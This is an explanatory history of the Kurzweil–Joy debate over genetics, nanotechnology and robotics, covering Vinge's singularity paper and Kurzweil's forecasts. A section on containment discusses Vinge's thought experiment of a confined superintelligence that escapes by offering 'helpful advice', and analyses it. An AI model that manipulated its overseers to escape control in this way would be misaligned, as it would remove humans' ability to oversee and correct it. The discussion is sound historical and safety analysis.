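# Ray Kurzweil, Bill Joy and the dispute over superhuman technology, 1998–2003

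## Who were Kurzweil and Joy, and how did their argument begin?

Ray Kurzweil and Bill Joy are American technologists who argued in public, from 2000 onwards, over whether the most powerful technologies of the new century would save humanity or destroy it. Kurzweil, an inventor, forecast in 1999 that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would eliminate most disease and let people merge with machines cleverer than themselves. Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, found much of that forecast believable. In April 2000 he wrote in the magazine *Wired* that the same three fields, which he abbreviated to GNR, could wipe out the human species, and that scientists should stop pursuing some of the knowledge behind them. The two men still agreed on a lot. Kurzweil (2001), in *The 21st Century*, remarked that he very often ended up defending Joy's scenarios when other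 panellists attacked them as technically unfeasible.

### Two careers

Kurzweil, born in New York in 1948, worked in pattern recognition, which involves getting computers to find shapes and regularities in data. In the early 1970s computers could read printed text only in one particular style of type. Kurzweil wrote a program that could read any typeface and then, he told AccessWorld in *The Man and the Machine*, looked for a use for it. A blind man sitting next to him on an aeroplane gave him the idea of a reading machine. The machine also needed a flatbed scanner and a program to turn any text into speech, and Kurzweil's company developed both. According to Lemelson-MIT's *Raymond Kurzweil*, the finished device scanned a page line by line, identified each character, worked out the pronunciation from stored rules and spoke the result through a synthesizer.

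Kurzweil announced his reading machine on 13 January 1976, and that evening it read out Walter Cronkite's sign-off on the CBS news. It had 64 kilobytes of memory and cost between $30,000 and $50,000. Stevie Wonder heard about it on the news and became one of the first users. His later complaints about thin-sounding electronic instruments led Kurzweil to build a synthesizer that could pass for a grand piano. Kurzweil then developed commercial speech recognition. By 2000 he had founded and sold four companies, as the chairman of Partisan Review's *Information Technology Symposium* (2000) said when introducing him. His first book of forecasts, *The Age of Intelligent Machines*, had come out in 1990.

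Joy, six years younger, built things that most of their users never see. He arrived at Berkeley as a graduate student in the mid-1970s and began improving Unix, a Bell Labs operating system (the software that runs a computer's hardware and its other programs). He copied his improvements onto tapes and posted them to other universities for $50 each. Within a few years the tapes carried a complete operating system, Berkeley Unix, and the US defence research agency DARPA was paying for the work. An episode Joy recounted in *Oral History of Bill Joy* (Bochannek, 2011) gives an idea of his standing among engineers. The existing code for TCP/IP, the rules by which computers exchange data over the internet, overloaded the processor when Berkeley ran it on a fast local network. Many people blamed the rules themselves, but Joy's group rewrote the code and it ran at the network's full speed. The Computer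 History Museum describes Berkeley Unix as the first open-source operating system with TCP/IP built in.

In 1982 Joy joined three other men in their twenties to found Sun Microsystems, which made powerful desktop computers for scientists and engineers. There he helped design microprocessors, including the SPARC family. In the 1990s, from a small laboratory in Aspen, Colorado, he worked on Java, a programming language meant to give the same results on any machine. Kurzweil has said that Joy invented Java, but the publisher InformIT credits Joy with "a central role in shaping" it, which fits better with his own habit of saying "we".

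Joy's warning made the news because of this record. On the day the essay went on sale, the reporter John Markoff (2000) presented him as an "unlikely prophet" who had broken ranks with a habitually optimistic industry. Two days later a subscriber to the nettime mailing list, cisler (2000), in *Bill Joy on the threats of technology*, recommended the essay for its author's credentials, while noting that other people had said the same things. Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, also wrote that the warnings were not entirely new, and compared the fuss to the attention George Soros, a currency speculator, received when he criticised unrestrained capitalism.

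### The bar at Lake Tahoe

Kurzweil and Joy met in the autumn of 1998 at Telecosm, a technology conference run by the writer George Gilder. Kurzweil gave a talk there, then joined John Searle, a Berkeley philosopher who studies consciousness, on a panel about Kurzweil's forthcoming book. Dembski, who moderated the panel, writes in *Are We Spiritual Machines?* (2021) that the event took place at Lake Tahoe.

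Joy, who was also speaking at the conference, missed both the talk and the panel. *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) describes how he was sitting in the hotel bar with Searle when Kurzweil walked up and the two panellists resumed their argument. Kurzweil maintained that technology would improve faster and faster, and that people would become robots or fuse with them. Searle replied that this could not happen, because robots could not be conscious. That objection matters a good deal to anyone hoping to live on inside a machine, but it is less reassuring to someone worried about what the machines might do, since a robot could presumably displace people without being conscious. Kurzweil had expected his exchange with Searle to cause the greater controversy, and later observed that not many people were interested in consciousness.

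Until then Joy had thought of intelligent robots as science fiction. He was shaken to hear the case for them from an engineer whose predictions had often become products. Kurzweil gave him a preprint of part of *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, and reading it convinced Joy that Kurzweil was understating the chance of a bad outcome. He was most troubled by a passage Kurzweil had quoted from Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, about people drifting into dependence on machines.

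Kurzweil's account, in Partisan Review's *The Ascendance of Science and Technology* (2002), also places the conversation in a bar and names Lake Tahoe, which Joy's essay does not. Kurzweil said the conversation took place "three and a half years ago". He was speaking at a Boston University conference held on 10 and 11 May 2002, advertised as Partisan Review's *The Changing Role of Intellectuals, Artists, and Scientists in America, 1952-2002* (2002). That puts the conversation in November 1998, which fits Joy's date. Kurzweil also said that Joy's article came out about eight months after the meeting, but the gap was closer to a year and a half. He seems to have been careless with intervals that day. In the same discussion he dated an exchange at Harvard to "a few months ago", although he had told the same story in November 2000 as something a few weeks old.

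Their accounts also differ on who brought up the dangers. In Joy's version, Kurzweil described a utopia and Joy saw the trouble with it. Kurzweil recalled that critics had faulted his first book for neglecting the dangers, so he wrote about them in his second, and Joy picked them up from there. The Kaczynski passage supports Kurzweil's account, since Joy found it in Kurzweil's book. By 2011 Joy was leaving Kurzweil out of the story. He told Bochannek that the idea for the essay had come to him while he was working on poverty at the Aspen Institute, a policy forum, and that an editor at *Wired* had helped him shape it. This does not necessarily contradict his earlier account, since the essay mentions two Aspen events at which he had raised the subject.

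### The technologies as they stood in 1999

Genetic engineering was the furthest along of the fields that worried Joy. It means altering an organism by adding, removing or rewriting genes, the stretches of DNA that carry the instructions for building and running a cell. Cells copy their DNA when they divide, so a change made in one bacterium passes to all its descendants. Human insulin produced this way was already an ordinary medicine. Joy, drawing on an editorial by Amory and Hunter Lovins, wrote that American regulators had approved about 50 engineered crops for unlimited release, and that more than half the world's soybeans and a third of its corn contained genes from other forms of life. The cost of reading DNA was also falling. Kurzweil put it at over $10 per base pair, a single letter of the genetic text, at the start of the 1990s and under a cent ten years later.

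The kind of nanotechnology that mattered to both men did not yet exist. The physicist Richard Feynman had suggested in 1959 that people might one day build things by arranging atoms, and the engineer Eric Drexler developed the idea in *Engines of Creation* (1986). Drexler proposed an assembler, a molecular machine that would build products by putting atoms or molecules in chosen places. An assembler could also build another assembler, which would make the scheme cheap, because one machine would become about a billion after doubling thirty times. Joy had liked the book in the 1980s and had spoken about the ethics of the field at a conference in 1989, but physicists then persuaded him that assemblers might never work, and he turned to other things. In the summer of 1999 the physicist Brosl Hasslacher told him that molecular electronics, meaning circuits whose parts are individual molecules,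 had become practical. Joy went back to Drexler's work and decided that the breakthrough to assemblers was quite likely within twenty years. Molecular circuits are far from a machine that copies itself, and much of the later technical argument was about that gap.

Joy used "robotics" to mean intelligent machines at least as much as moving ones. Little of this existed yet. Pet robots had just come on the market, and Joy, who had spent two decades trying to stop software from crashing, wrote that he had never felt he was designing anything that could think. Kurzweil rated the computers of 2000 somewhere between an insect's brain and a mouse's, and not as well organised as either. The expectation of more capable machines was based on projecting progress forward. Hans Moravec, a founder of the robotics programme at Carnegie Mellon University, had also done this and concluded that robots would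 eventually succeed humans. The term also covered the hope that a person might transfer his or her mind into a machine and so escape death.

These projections rested on Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors (tiny switches) on a chip doubles at regular intervals. Kurzweil gave the interval as about 24 months. He said smaller transistors also run twice as fast, because electrons have less far to travel, so computing power quadruples in that time. The shrinking has to stop when the parts are only a few atoms across, which Kurzweil said in November 2000 was 10 to 18 years away. Joy had long expected trouble from about 2010. Molecular electronics changed his mind here too, and he now thought the pace could hold for another thirty years, so that by 2030 machines would be a million times as powerful as personal computers were when he wrote. People used the name Moore's law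 for several different rates of growth. Joy's factor of a million is about twenty doublings, or one every eighteen months. Over the same thirty years, Kurzweil's interval gives a factor of roughly 33,000 for the number of transistors alone, and about a billion if their speed is counted as well.

### From the bar to the magazine

The main dates run as follows.

- 1993: Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, argues that intelligence greater than human is a few decades away, and considers both a happy outcome and human extinction.
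- Autumn 1998: Joy meets Kurzweil at Telecosm.
- 1999: Kurzweil publishes *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and Moravec publishes *Robot: Mere Machine to Transcendent Mind*.
- 2 October 1999: Joy speaks to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, which has just elected him a member.
- 13 March 2000: the April issue of *Wired*, with Joy's essay, goes on sale.
- 1 April 2000: both men take part in a Stanford symposium, reported in The Integrity Papers' *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?* (2000).
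- 23 October 2000: Kurzweil's reply to Joy appears in the trade magazine *Interactive Week*. The two share a panel at Harvard that autumn.
- 7 December 2001: they record a joint discussion, Hoover Institution's *Future Shock* (2001).

Joy had already made much of his case in public five months before the essay, in his Academy talk. The Academy's *Bulletin* held the talk back until May 2000 because of his agreement with *Wired*, and its editor described the essay as an expanded version. *Technology and Humanity Reach A Crossroads* (Joy, 2000) already includes the prediction of computers a million times as powerful by 2029 and the hope of ending disease and poverty. It also includes Joy's central worry, that small groups would be able to use the new technologies, whereas nuclear, chemical and biological weapons had often needed large plants or rare expertise. Joy also used the doomsday argument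 of the cosmologist Brandon Carter. Roughly, if humanity had a very long future, people alive now would be strangely early among all the humans who ever live, which is some reason to suspect that the future is short. In the essay, this argument appears only in a footnote.

The essay added stories about the bar and Kaczynski and a long history of the atomic bomb, but it also changed the argument. In October Joy had said the danger came from small, portable technologies, whereas in *Wired* he attributed it above all to self-replication, the ability of an organism or machine to make copies that can copy themselves in turn. He coined the term "knowledge-enabled mass destruction" for harm on a vast scale that requires know-how but no rare materials. He also shortened his timetable. He had told the Academy that artificial intelligences surpassing humans might well arrive "within the next century",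 but he wrote in *Wired* that an intelligent robot seemed possible by 2030.

The essay's largest addition was its remedy, relinquishment, which was Joy's word for holding back the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. The talk had proposed no limits on research. Joy closed it by asking for a discussion of what humanity wanted to become, guided by spiritual, artistic and ethical values. He may have come to favor relinquishment over the winter, or he may equally have favored it in October and thought a short speech at an induction ceremony, given on behalf of the mathematical and physical sciences, was the wrong place to tell scientists to stop.

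## What had Vernor Vinge already said about extinction and paradise?

Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and science-fiction writer, presented *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) at a symposium sponsored by NASA in March 1993. He predicted in the abstract that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He treated human extinction and human immortality as possible results of the same event. He also argued that no government could stop it, which is an objection to the proposal Joy made seven years later to hold back dangerous research.

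### The forecast and the word

Vinge described four routes to superhuman intelligence. Engineers might build a computer that was awake and cleverer than any person. A large network might "wake up", together with its users. People might become so closely linked to their computers that the combination counted as superhuman. Biologists might find ways to improve the brain itself. The first three routes depend largely on better hardware, which had improved steadily for decades, and Vinge extrapolated from that trend. Charles Platt had pointed out to him that enthusiasts for artificial intelligence had been making such claims for thirty years, so Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

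Vinge expected superhuman intelligence to change everything because intelligence speeds up progress. Natural selection tests a new design by letting animals live or die. People can test ideas in their heads, thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such simulations even faster would speed up progress again. They could also design more intelligent machines, so each round might take less time than the one before. Vinge offered this mostly as an analogy and said he saw no reason why it should not happen. One possible reason is that each improvement may be harder to find than the last. Progress would then keep accelerating only if the machines' design ability grew faster than the difficulty of the problems.

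Vinge took the idea of machines designing ever better machines from the mathematician I. J. Good. In 1965 Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine before 2000. He said it would be the last invention people needed to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

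Vinge objected that a machine of this kind would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits, and that Good had not pursued the most disturbing consequences. That is fair to the 1965 passage but less fair to Good, who had said six years earlier, in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959), that the explosion might lead to a utopia or to the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled it. He thought the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings. In 1965 he mentioned the danger only in a proviso, which was odd because people would have to rely on the machine's docility before they had its instructions for keeping it docile. Vinge's comparison is also incomplete, because rabbits had no say in what humans would want, whereas the builders of a machine have at least some chance to decide what it is for.

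Vinge gave the idea its name. He recalled in 2001 that he first spoke of a "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982. The *Singularity* entry in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction gives his short article in the January 1983 issue of *Omni* as the earliest printed use it records. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving regularly, as 1/x does at zero. Vinge's article compared the coming change to the space-time at the centre of a black hole. He later explained that he meant a place where an old model fails, and that nothing has to become infinite. The mathematician John von Neumann had used the word earlier. In a tribute published in 1958, his colleague Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation about technology accelerating towards "some essential singularity" beyond which human affairs could not go on as before. Vinge thought von Neumann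 had ordinary progress in mind, whereas Vinge considered the creation of something smarter than people essential.

Vinge believed that science-fiction writers had noticed the problem first, because their job was to work out what technology would do. In *Omni* he complained that a story set more than a century ahead now needed an intervening nuclear war to slow progress enough for readers to recognise the world.

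### How it might fail to happen

Vinge took seriously the possibility that he was wrong. John Searle and the physicist Roger Penrose had both argued against thinking machines. In August 1992, the computer company Thinking Machines held a workshop on building one. Most participants disagreed with Searle and Penrose, but they could not settle how much computing the brain does. A minority thought the largest computers of the day were within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. The majority accepted Moravec's estimate that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than most people believed, which could leave computers short by a factor of ten billion.

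Even that last figure only delays superhuman intelligence if hardware keeps improving. A factor of ten billion is about 33 doublings, or fifty years at one doubling every eighteen months. For superhuman intelligence never to arrive, Vinge added a second assumption, that chips would become too complicated for people to design the next generation without automating the work, and that they would fail to automate it. Hardware improvement would then level off in the early 2000s. People would have very powerful hardware and superb audio and video, but no machine would wake up. They would probably think of it as a golden age, but it would also be the end of progress, much as the biologist Gunther Stent had predicted in 1969.

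In 1998 he gave this failure a half-joking formula, "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", under which the effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of the power of the hardware, so that exponential progress in chips would produce only linear progress in what people could do with them. Vinge admitted that he had no measure of "effectiveness" and did not claim that the law was true. He would bet on the Counterpoint if programmers went on engineering large systems step by step. But he thought the Singularity was likely if they turned to unpredictable, more biological methods, and that in ten or fifteen years the most powerful systems might then be easiest to describe as animals. The large neural networks of the 2020s, which learn from data and often surprise their makers, fit the second case quite well.

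### Why nobody could prevent it or contain it

Vinge wrote that if the Singularity can happen, it will, even if every government understands the threat and is in deadly fear of it. Each advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a country that forbids the next step only ensures that someone else takes it first.

This seems inconsistent with his reply to Good. If a superhuman machine is nobody's tool, its owner gains no advantage, and a government that understood this would have no reason to race. But Vinge also remarked that the decisive step will probably surprise even the researchers who take it. This can repair the argument, because each earlier step does give an advantage and nobody knows which one is the last. The repaired argument is strong against one country stopping alone, but weaker against an agreement that all the competitors keep, since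 that would remove the advantage. Vinge asserted that such restraint would fail, but did not examine how people might enforce it.

Drexler, whose book on nanotechnology had impressed Joy, agreed that superhuman machines were coming and that they were a threat. He thought people could confine them with physical barriers or rules, and use their results after inspecting them. Vinge thought confinement was impractical in principle. He asked the reader to imagine being locked in a house, with limited access to data, by masters who think a million times more slowly. Vinge was sure that within a few years of the prisoner's time, the prisoner would come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set him free.

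At that ratio, one second outside is about eleven and a half days inside, and a guard who takes a ten-minute break gives the prisoner nineteen years to plan. But if the incoming data contain nothing about the lock or the guard, more thinking will not necessarily supply it, and the prisoner must wait a very long time for the result of every experiment on the guard. Vinge doubted that speed was enough. He called a merely faster human-level mind "weak superhumanity", and asked whether a dog's mind, run at high speed for a thousand years, would ever reach a human insight. The story also assumes that the prisoner wants to escape, as the reader certainly would, but a machine might not.

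The point about advice is the best part of the argument. People would build such a machine to act on its advice, and they would often be unable to check a design they could not have produced themselves. A confined machine would be safe if nobody used its suggestions, but it would also be useless. Vinge's *Technological Singularity* (1993), the slightly altered version that appeared in *Whole Earth Review*, leaves out the advice and says only that the prisoner would find a way to escape, which is much less convincing.

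Vinge again used competition to argue against rules such as Isaac Asimov's fictional laws, which require robots to obey and protect people. He thought rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly less able than one without them, so people competing with each other would favour the dangerous model. This argument assumes that safety reduces ability and that buyers care more about ability. A long list of forbidden actions probably would reduce a machine's ability. It is less obvious that Good's 1959 proposal would, because a machine that aims to serve its owner has no evident handicap at anything the owner wants done. Most people would also pay to avoid a machine that might turn on them, but they have less reason to pay when the harm would fall on strangers. Vinge's argument is strongest in that case, and it describes a failure of markets and governments more than a limit on engineering.

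### The worst case and the best

Vinge thought things could get "pretty bad". The human race might die out, though he did not think that was necessarily the most frightening possibility. A very powerful mind would probably consist of many parts, some of them about as capable as a person. A few of these might only process signals, and would be more like whales than humans. Others might be very like people, but so devoted to a single task that a doctor today would put them in a mental hospital. None of them would have to be flesh and blood, yet they might be the nearest thing to humanity left. He contrasted this with a principle he remembered as Good's, the "Meta-Golden Rule", which tells people to treat their inferiors as they would like their superiors to treat them. Vinge loved the idea, but he could not find where Good had published it, and he admitted that most of his friends did not believe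 it because it is hard to say what the stronger party would gain.

At the other extreme, Vinge imagined that people would become their own successors, and remembering their origins would temper any injustice. Those who chose not to change would be treated kindly, perhaps even given the appearance of being masters of godlike slaves. Progress would continue, and people could live for as long as they could make the universe last.

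Vinge thought nobody could prevent the Singularity, but that people still had some control over how it began, and that small changes at the start could have large effects. He put most of his hope in intelligence amplification, his term for making people superhumanly capable by connecting them to computers and networks. This was already happening without much notice. He guessed that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could get top marks on any written intelligence test. He also expected intelligence amplification to be easier than building a mind from nothing, because in humans evolution had already solved the hardest problems.

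Vinge's suggestions were mostly modest. Chess tournaments could admit teams made up of a person and a program. Designers could make portable interfaces, and decision programs that took guidance from the user as well as giving it. He thought the internet was the fastest-moving project and might bring on the Singularity before anything else. In the longer term, a direct link to the brain carrying only 100 bits a second would help stroke victims. A connection to the optic nerve might carry a million bits a second, but it would need an enormous web of precisely placed electrodes, and adding to the brain's existing pathways would be harder still. He wondered about growing the connections along with the brain, and proposed trying it in animal embryos.

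Vinge had hoped intelligence amplification would prove clearly safer, since people would take part in the change. By the end of the discussion he was sure only that the proposals deserved consideration and might give people more options. One of his informal reviewers had pointed out that amplifying individuals would create a sinister elite. Amplification would also preserve human values, including the ones that cause wars. Humans carry millions of years of deadly competition in their make-up, and a machine designed from scratch might be gentler.

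Vinge also saw a problem that safety could not remove. A mind that lived for thousands of years without growing would end up repeating itself like a tape loop. A mind that did grow would eventually look back on its original self with perhaps no more fellow-feeling than an adult has for an embryo. Vinge expected superhuman minds to exchange thoughts much faster than speech allows, to copy and merge parts of themselves, and to expand or contract to fit the problem at hand. Such a world would satisfy some very old wishes, such as truly knowing one another, but he wrote that from another angle it looks a lot like the worst case, in which minds are parts of something larger.

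Vinge concluded that the new era would be too different for the usual frame of good and evil, which assumes separate, unchanging minds with only thin connections between them. He has a point, since wrongs such as murder and slavery are done to a distinct person, and it is unclear how to count persons who divide and merge. But his two cases still differ after minds merge, because in one people choose to join and in the other something uses them as parts. Consent may become hard to define for such minds, but it does not obviously stop mattering, and until the change comes, separate people still make the choice.

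### What Vinge thought later

In a *Wired* interview published in 1995 and preserved by Elon University, Vinge said that things beyond the Singularity were "completely unknowable". Three years later, the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to comment on the idea, and 13 did, according to Hanson's *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. Several of them attacked the claim of unknowability, and Vinge retreated to saying that superhuman intelligence seemed plausible if technical progress continued, and that progress after it would be "qualitatively less understandable" than in the past. Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, was mostly satisfied but noted that Vinge still liked the word "unknowable". The concession matters for any discussion of dangers, because if nothing could be known about what lay beyond the Singularity, there would be no grounds for preferring one way of reaching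 it to another.

Vinge then turned to how fast the transition might happen. A soft takeoff takes years, and people may disagree about when it began. A hard takeoff might take less than 100 hours and come without obvious warning. In a September message titled *Singularity*, Vinge (1998) ranked the outcomes he would bet on, though he called the bet foolish. He put a very hard takeoff first, arising from huge numbers of small connected devices. His second choice was no Singularity at all, because programmers never master complexity. Intelligence amplification and a gentle merging of society and its machines tied for third. Seven years later, in his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, Vinge (2005) called a hard takeoff "a Very Bad Thing" and still considered it plausible, even likely. He was hopeful about a soft takeoff.

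Vinge had come to see competition between states as a danger in itself. In his 1998 replies he imagined two countries with secret programmes, each convinced that the first to reach superintelligence would win for good. They would spy on each other with increasingly advanced technology and take greater and greater risks in the final hours, which he wrote "might be a real extinction event". Commenting on the young AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, with whom he felt great sympathy, he also observed that it is persuasive to call something both good and inevitable, and that many ideologies had benefited from this claim whether or not it was true. Vinge's own paper had also argued that superhuman intelligence was inevitable.

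In his 2005 talk, Vinge repeated that bans on research were futile and again discussed intelligence amplification, which might let researchers keep up with events even if it did not slow them. He now named the friend who feared turning violent primates into gods as Mike Gannis, who trusted only himself to go first. Vinge responded that public research should be encouraged, since nobody could ban secret military research, and that the benefits should be spread as widely as possible.

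In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) still considered the Singularity the most likely non-catastrophic outcome. He spent the talk on the alternatives, including a return to nuclear stand-off and a long cycle of collapse and recovery, and recommended self-sufficient settlements in space as the best hope for long-term survival. The last talks on his own list of his nonfiction, from 2012 and 2013, are about group minds and other kinds of mind. He died in 2024, six years before the end of the period in which he had expected the Singularity.

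### What reached Joy and Kurzweil

Joy's essay never mentions Vinge or uses the word "singularity". This is a little surprising, because in 1993 Vinge had thanked Howard Davidson of Sun Microsystems, Joy's own company, for discussing the draft. Somebody at Sun therefore knew the paper, though Joy may not have. Joy complained about people who told him that experts had already written about all this, which was a fair point in Vinge's case.

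In Vinge's paper the danger comes from minds greater than ours, whereas Joy was at least as worried about ordinary people with a self-copying germ or machine. Vinge also touched on that danger in 1998, two years before Joy's essay, when he expected that smaller groups might soon use weapons of mass destruction. In 2007 he asked how close technology was to giving "irritable individuals the power to kill us all".

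What Kurzweil most clearly took from Vinge is the word "singularity", which he put in the title of *The Singularity Is Near* in 2005. Six years later a writer in the *New Yorker* introduced it as Kurzweil's own term, though a website of Kurzweil's writings reprints the 1993 paper, under the title *What is the Singularity?*, with a note crediting Vinge. It is harder to say how much of Kurzweil's thinking also came from Vinge, since both men were extrapolating from the same trends in computer hardware. Vinge in turn cited Kurzweil's new book in his 2005 talk as one example of a soft takeoff, the kind he thought people had reason to be hopeful about.

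## What did Kurzweil forecast, and why did he expect a good outcome?

Vinge gave a range of dates for superhuman intelligence and doubted that people could understand much of what came after it. Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* was far more specific. It describes life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099, all in the present tense. Kurzweil invented a reader called Molly, who argues with him at the ends of chapters and grows older as the dates go by. When he asks her in 2009 how his predictions have done, she answers "not very well" and complains that the translating telephones keep making mistakes.

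### The world in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099

Kurzweil forecast that by 2009 a $1,000 personal computer would do about a trillion calculations a second, and people would wear a dozen or so computers in their clothes and jewellery. They would dictate most of what they wrote, and their telephones would translate as they spoke. Virtual reality would look and sound convincing but provide little sensation of touch. Computers would still fail the Turing test, in which a judge holds typed conversations with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which, but people would be increasingly confident that computers would pass it within another ten or twenty years.

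By then, bioengineered treatments have reduced the toll of cancer and heart disease, and doctors nearly always use software to help make a diagnosis. Molly goes further and reports that new drugs have eliminated most cancers as a major killer. Kurzweil replies that he was not willing to predict that in 1998 because there was too little evidence. Through Molly, he can express a hope without presenting it as one of his predictions.

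In Kurzweil's forecast, a computer with roughly the raw computing power of a human brain costs $4,000 by 2019. Displays in glasses or contact lenses lay virtual objects over the real world or block it out, and a special booth adds a fully convincing sense of touch. Software does most of the teaching. Some people have begun to take automated personalities as companions and even lovers. Many paralysed people walk with the help of nerve stimulation and robotic supports, while implants for blind people exist but do not yet work well enough for most of them.

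In Kurzweil's forecast for 2029, $1,000 buys the computing capacity of about a thousand human brains. Direct connections carry large amounts of information into and out of the brain, and implants are becoming available to improve sight, hearing, memory and reasoning. Machines have read everything that people and other machines have written. They claim to be conscious, and most people accept the claim.

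In Kurzweil's forecast for 2099, there is no clear line between people and computers. Most conscious beings have no permanent body, and humans who exist as software vastly outnumber those who still think with natural neurons. Nearly all of those few have implants, and anyone without them cannot take a meaningful part in conversation with everyone else. Life expectancy no longer means anything. Kurzweil also expected that by late in the century nanotechnology would let furniture, buildings and people change form in a split second.

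He was not consistent about when people would start transferring their minds to machines. In an interview for The Christian Science Monitor's *'Human' machines*, he said that scanning a brain and re-creating its processes in a computer would be possible by 2029 and routine by 2040. In the book, people replace parts of their brains first, and transferring whole minds becomes more common in the second half of the century. He later gave firmer dates. Kurzweil (2006), in *How We Can Manage Our Way Through the Intertwined Promise and Peril*, the text of a 2005 lecture, put the Singularity at 2042. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), he has since said repeatedly that AI will be able to do everything a human can by 2029, and that by 2045 people will have multiplied their intelligence a billionfold by merging with it.

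### How he arrived at the dates

Kurzweil based his forecasts for computing power on a short calculation. He assumed that the brain has 100 billion neurons with about 1,000 connections each, and that every connection performs 200 calculations a second. That makes 20 million billion calculations a second for the whole brain. In 1997, $2,000 worth of specialised chips could do about 2 billion calculations of this kind a second. If that figure doubles every year, then after 23 doublings, in 2020, $2,000 would buy about 17 million billion calculations a second, close to the estimate for the brain.

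This also explains a discrepancy in the book, which prices a brain's worth of computing in 2019 at $4,000 in the chapter on that year but at $1,000 on the contents page. If the price halves every year, $4,000 in 2019 becomes $1,000 in 2021, so the chapter agrees with the calculation and the contents page is two years early. Kurzweil expected an ordinary personal computer, which is less suited to imitating neurons, to match the brain's computing capacity in 2025.

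Such dates are surprisingly hard to upset by attacking the estimate of the brain. At one doubling a year, an error of a factor of a thousand moves the date by only ten years. Kurzweil noted that other estimates were 10 to 1,000 times lower than his, which would bring the date forward. Even the pessimists at the 1992 workshop that Vinge described, who thought the computers of that time might fall short of the brain by a factor of ten billion, would at this rate have had to wait only until about 2025. The rate of doubling matters much more. Kurzweil assumed that it would hold for the whole century, so that a penny in 2099 would buy a billion times the computing capacity of ten billion human brains. (His own rate gives about 600 million times, which hardly matters at this scale.)

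Kurzweil acknowledged that a fast computer would not be intelligent without the right software, and he suggested two ways to get it. Engineers could train large neural networks, programs loosely modelled on the connections between neurons, until they could read, and then give them the world's books. Or they could scan a brain in enough detail to copy its methods. He compared scanning to the Human Genome Project, which would have taken thousands of years at 1991 speeds but which he expected to finish roughly on schedule because sequencing machines kept improving.

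The comparison works for speed, but the geneticists knew they had to record a sequence written in four chemical letters, whereas nobody knew which features of a neuron a brain scan had to capture. Kurzweil agreed that somebody would have to find out. So his dates for hardware extend a measured trend, but his dates for minds also depend on a guess about how quickly researchers will understand the brain or find a way to do without understanding it.

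Kurzweil was confident that a machine reaching the human level would "necessarily roar past it", because it would combine human understanding with the things computers already did better. Its circuits would be at least a million times faster than neurons, it would remember billions of facts perfectly, and it could pass what it had learned directly to other machines.

### The law of accelerating returns

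Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2020, when transistors could shrink no further, so it could not support these forecasts beyond that date. He argued from the history of computing that computers would keep improving anyway.

Kurzweil collected 49 notable machines dating from 1900 to 1998 and worked out how many calculations per second each gave for $1,000. Five of the machines were mechanical, three used electrical relays, eleven used vacuum tubes, twelve used separate transistors and eighteen used integrated circuits. He plotted the results on a logarithmic scale, on which exponential growth appears as a straight line. The points formed a nearly straight line that curved slightly upwards because growth was speeding up. Computing power per dollar had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by the end of the century.

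This is good evidence that the trend began before the chip and continued through four changes of technology. Kurzweil chose the machines himself. The earliest is the Analytical Engine, which Charles Babbage designed in the nineteenth century but never finished, so its speed and price are estimates. But any reasonable choice of machines would still show growth on this scale.

The slight upward curve is less secure. It might mean that the growth rate was itself growing, but the book also offers a more ordinary explanation. Smaller transistors are both faster and more numerous, and designers had only recently learned to use the extra transistors to do many calculations at once. That improvement would happen only once. In 1999 Kurzweil cautiously based his forecasts on ordinary exponential growth, but *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) stated as a finding that the growth was "double"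 exponential.

In the book, Kurzweil's explanation of the trend begins with the origin of the universe and a "Law of Time and Chaos", under which important events come further apart as disorder increases and closer together as order increases. He defined order as information that fits a purpose. Doubling the size of a telephone book, for example, adds information but no deeper order. The definition is sensible, but it provides no unit of measurement, so nobody can check whether the growth of order is exponential.

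In the 2001 essay's clearer version, evolution uses the results of one stage to produce the next, so each stage tends to arrive sooner. Cells took billions of years to appear, the main animal body plans took tens of millions and *Homo sapiens* took hundreds of thousands. Technology continues the process, because people make new tools with the tools they already have. Engineers designed the first computers on paper, but by the 1990s they were using computers to design the next ones. A successful method also attracts money, which speeds up progress further. Any single method eventually reaches its limits, but another replaces it and the overall growth continues.

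Kurzweil knew that most exponential growth ends. Rabbits introduced to Australia, for example, multiply until they run out of food or meet a predator. He thought technology was different because innovation removes the limits, and because technology needs only two things, both unlimited, which are the order it has already accumulated and the disorder around it that supplies new options. But this shows only that progress can continue. It will stay exponential only if people's tools also improve at least as fast as the remaining problems get harder, and Kurzweil did not show that they would.

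Kurzweil's forecast also depended on a new technology being ready each time an old one reached its limit. In his 2005 lecture he said that the approaching end of one method creates pressure to find another. Engineers kept shrinking vacuum tubes until they could shrink them no further, and then took up the transistor, which already had a small market in radios. Such pressure explains why people search for a replacement, but it does not guarantee that one is physically possible, and four successful changes in one industry are a small sample. In 1999 the candidates included chips with many layers, computing with light or DNA, and nanotubes, tiny cylinders of carbon that can act as transistors. Kurzweil thought three-dimensional circuits would come next. He excluded quantum computers, which exploit the odd behaviour of very small particles, from his projections.

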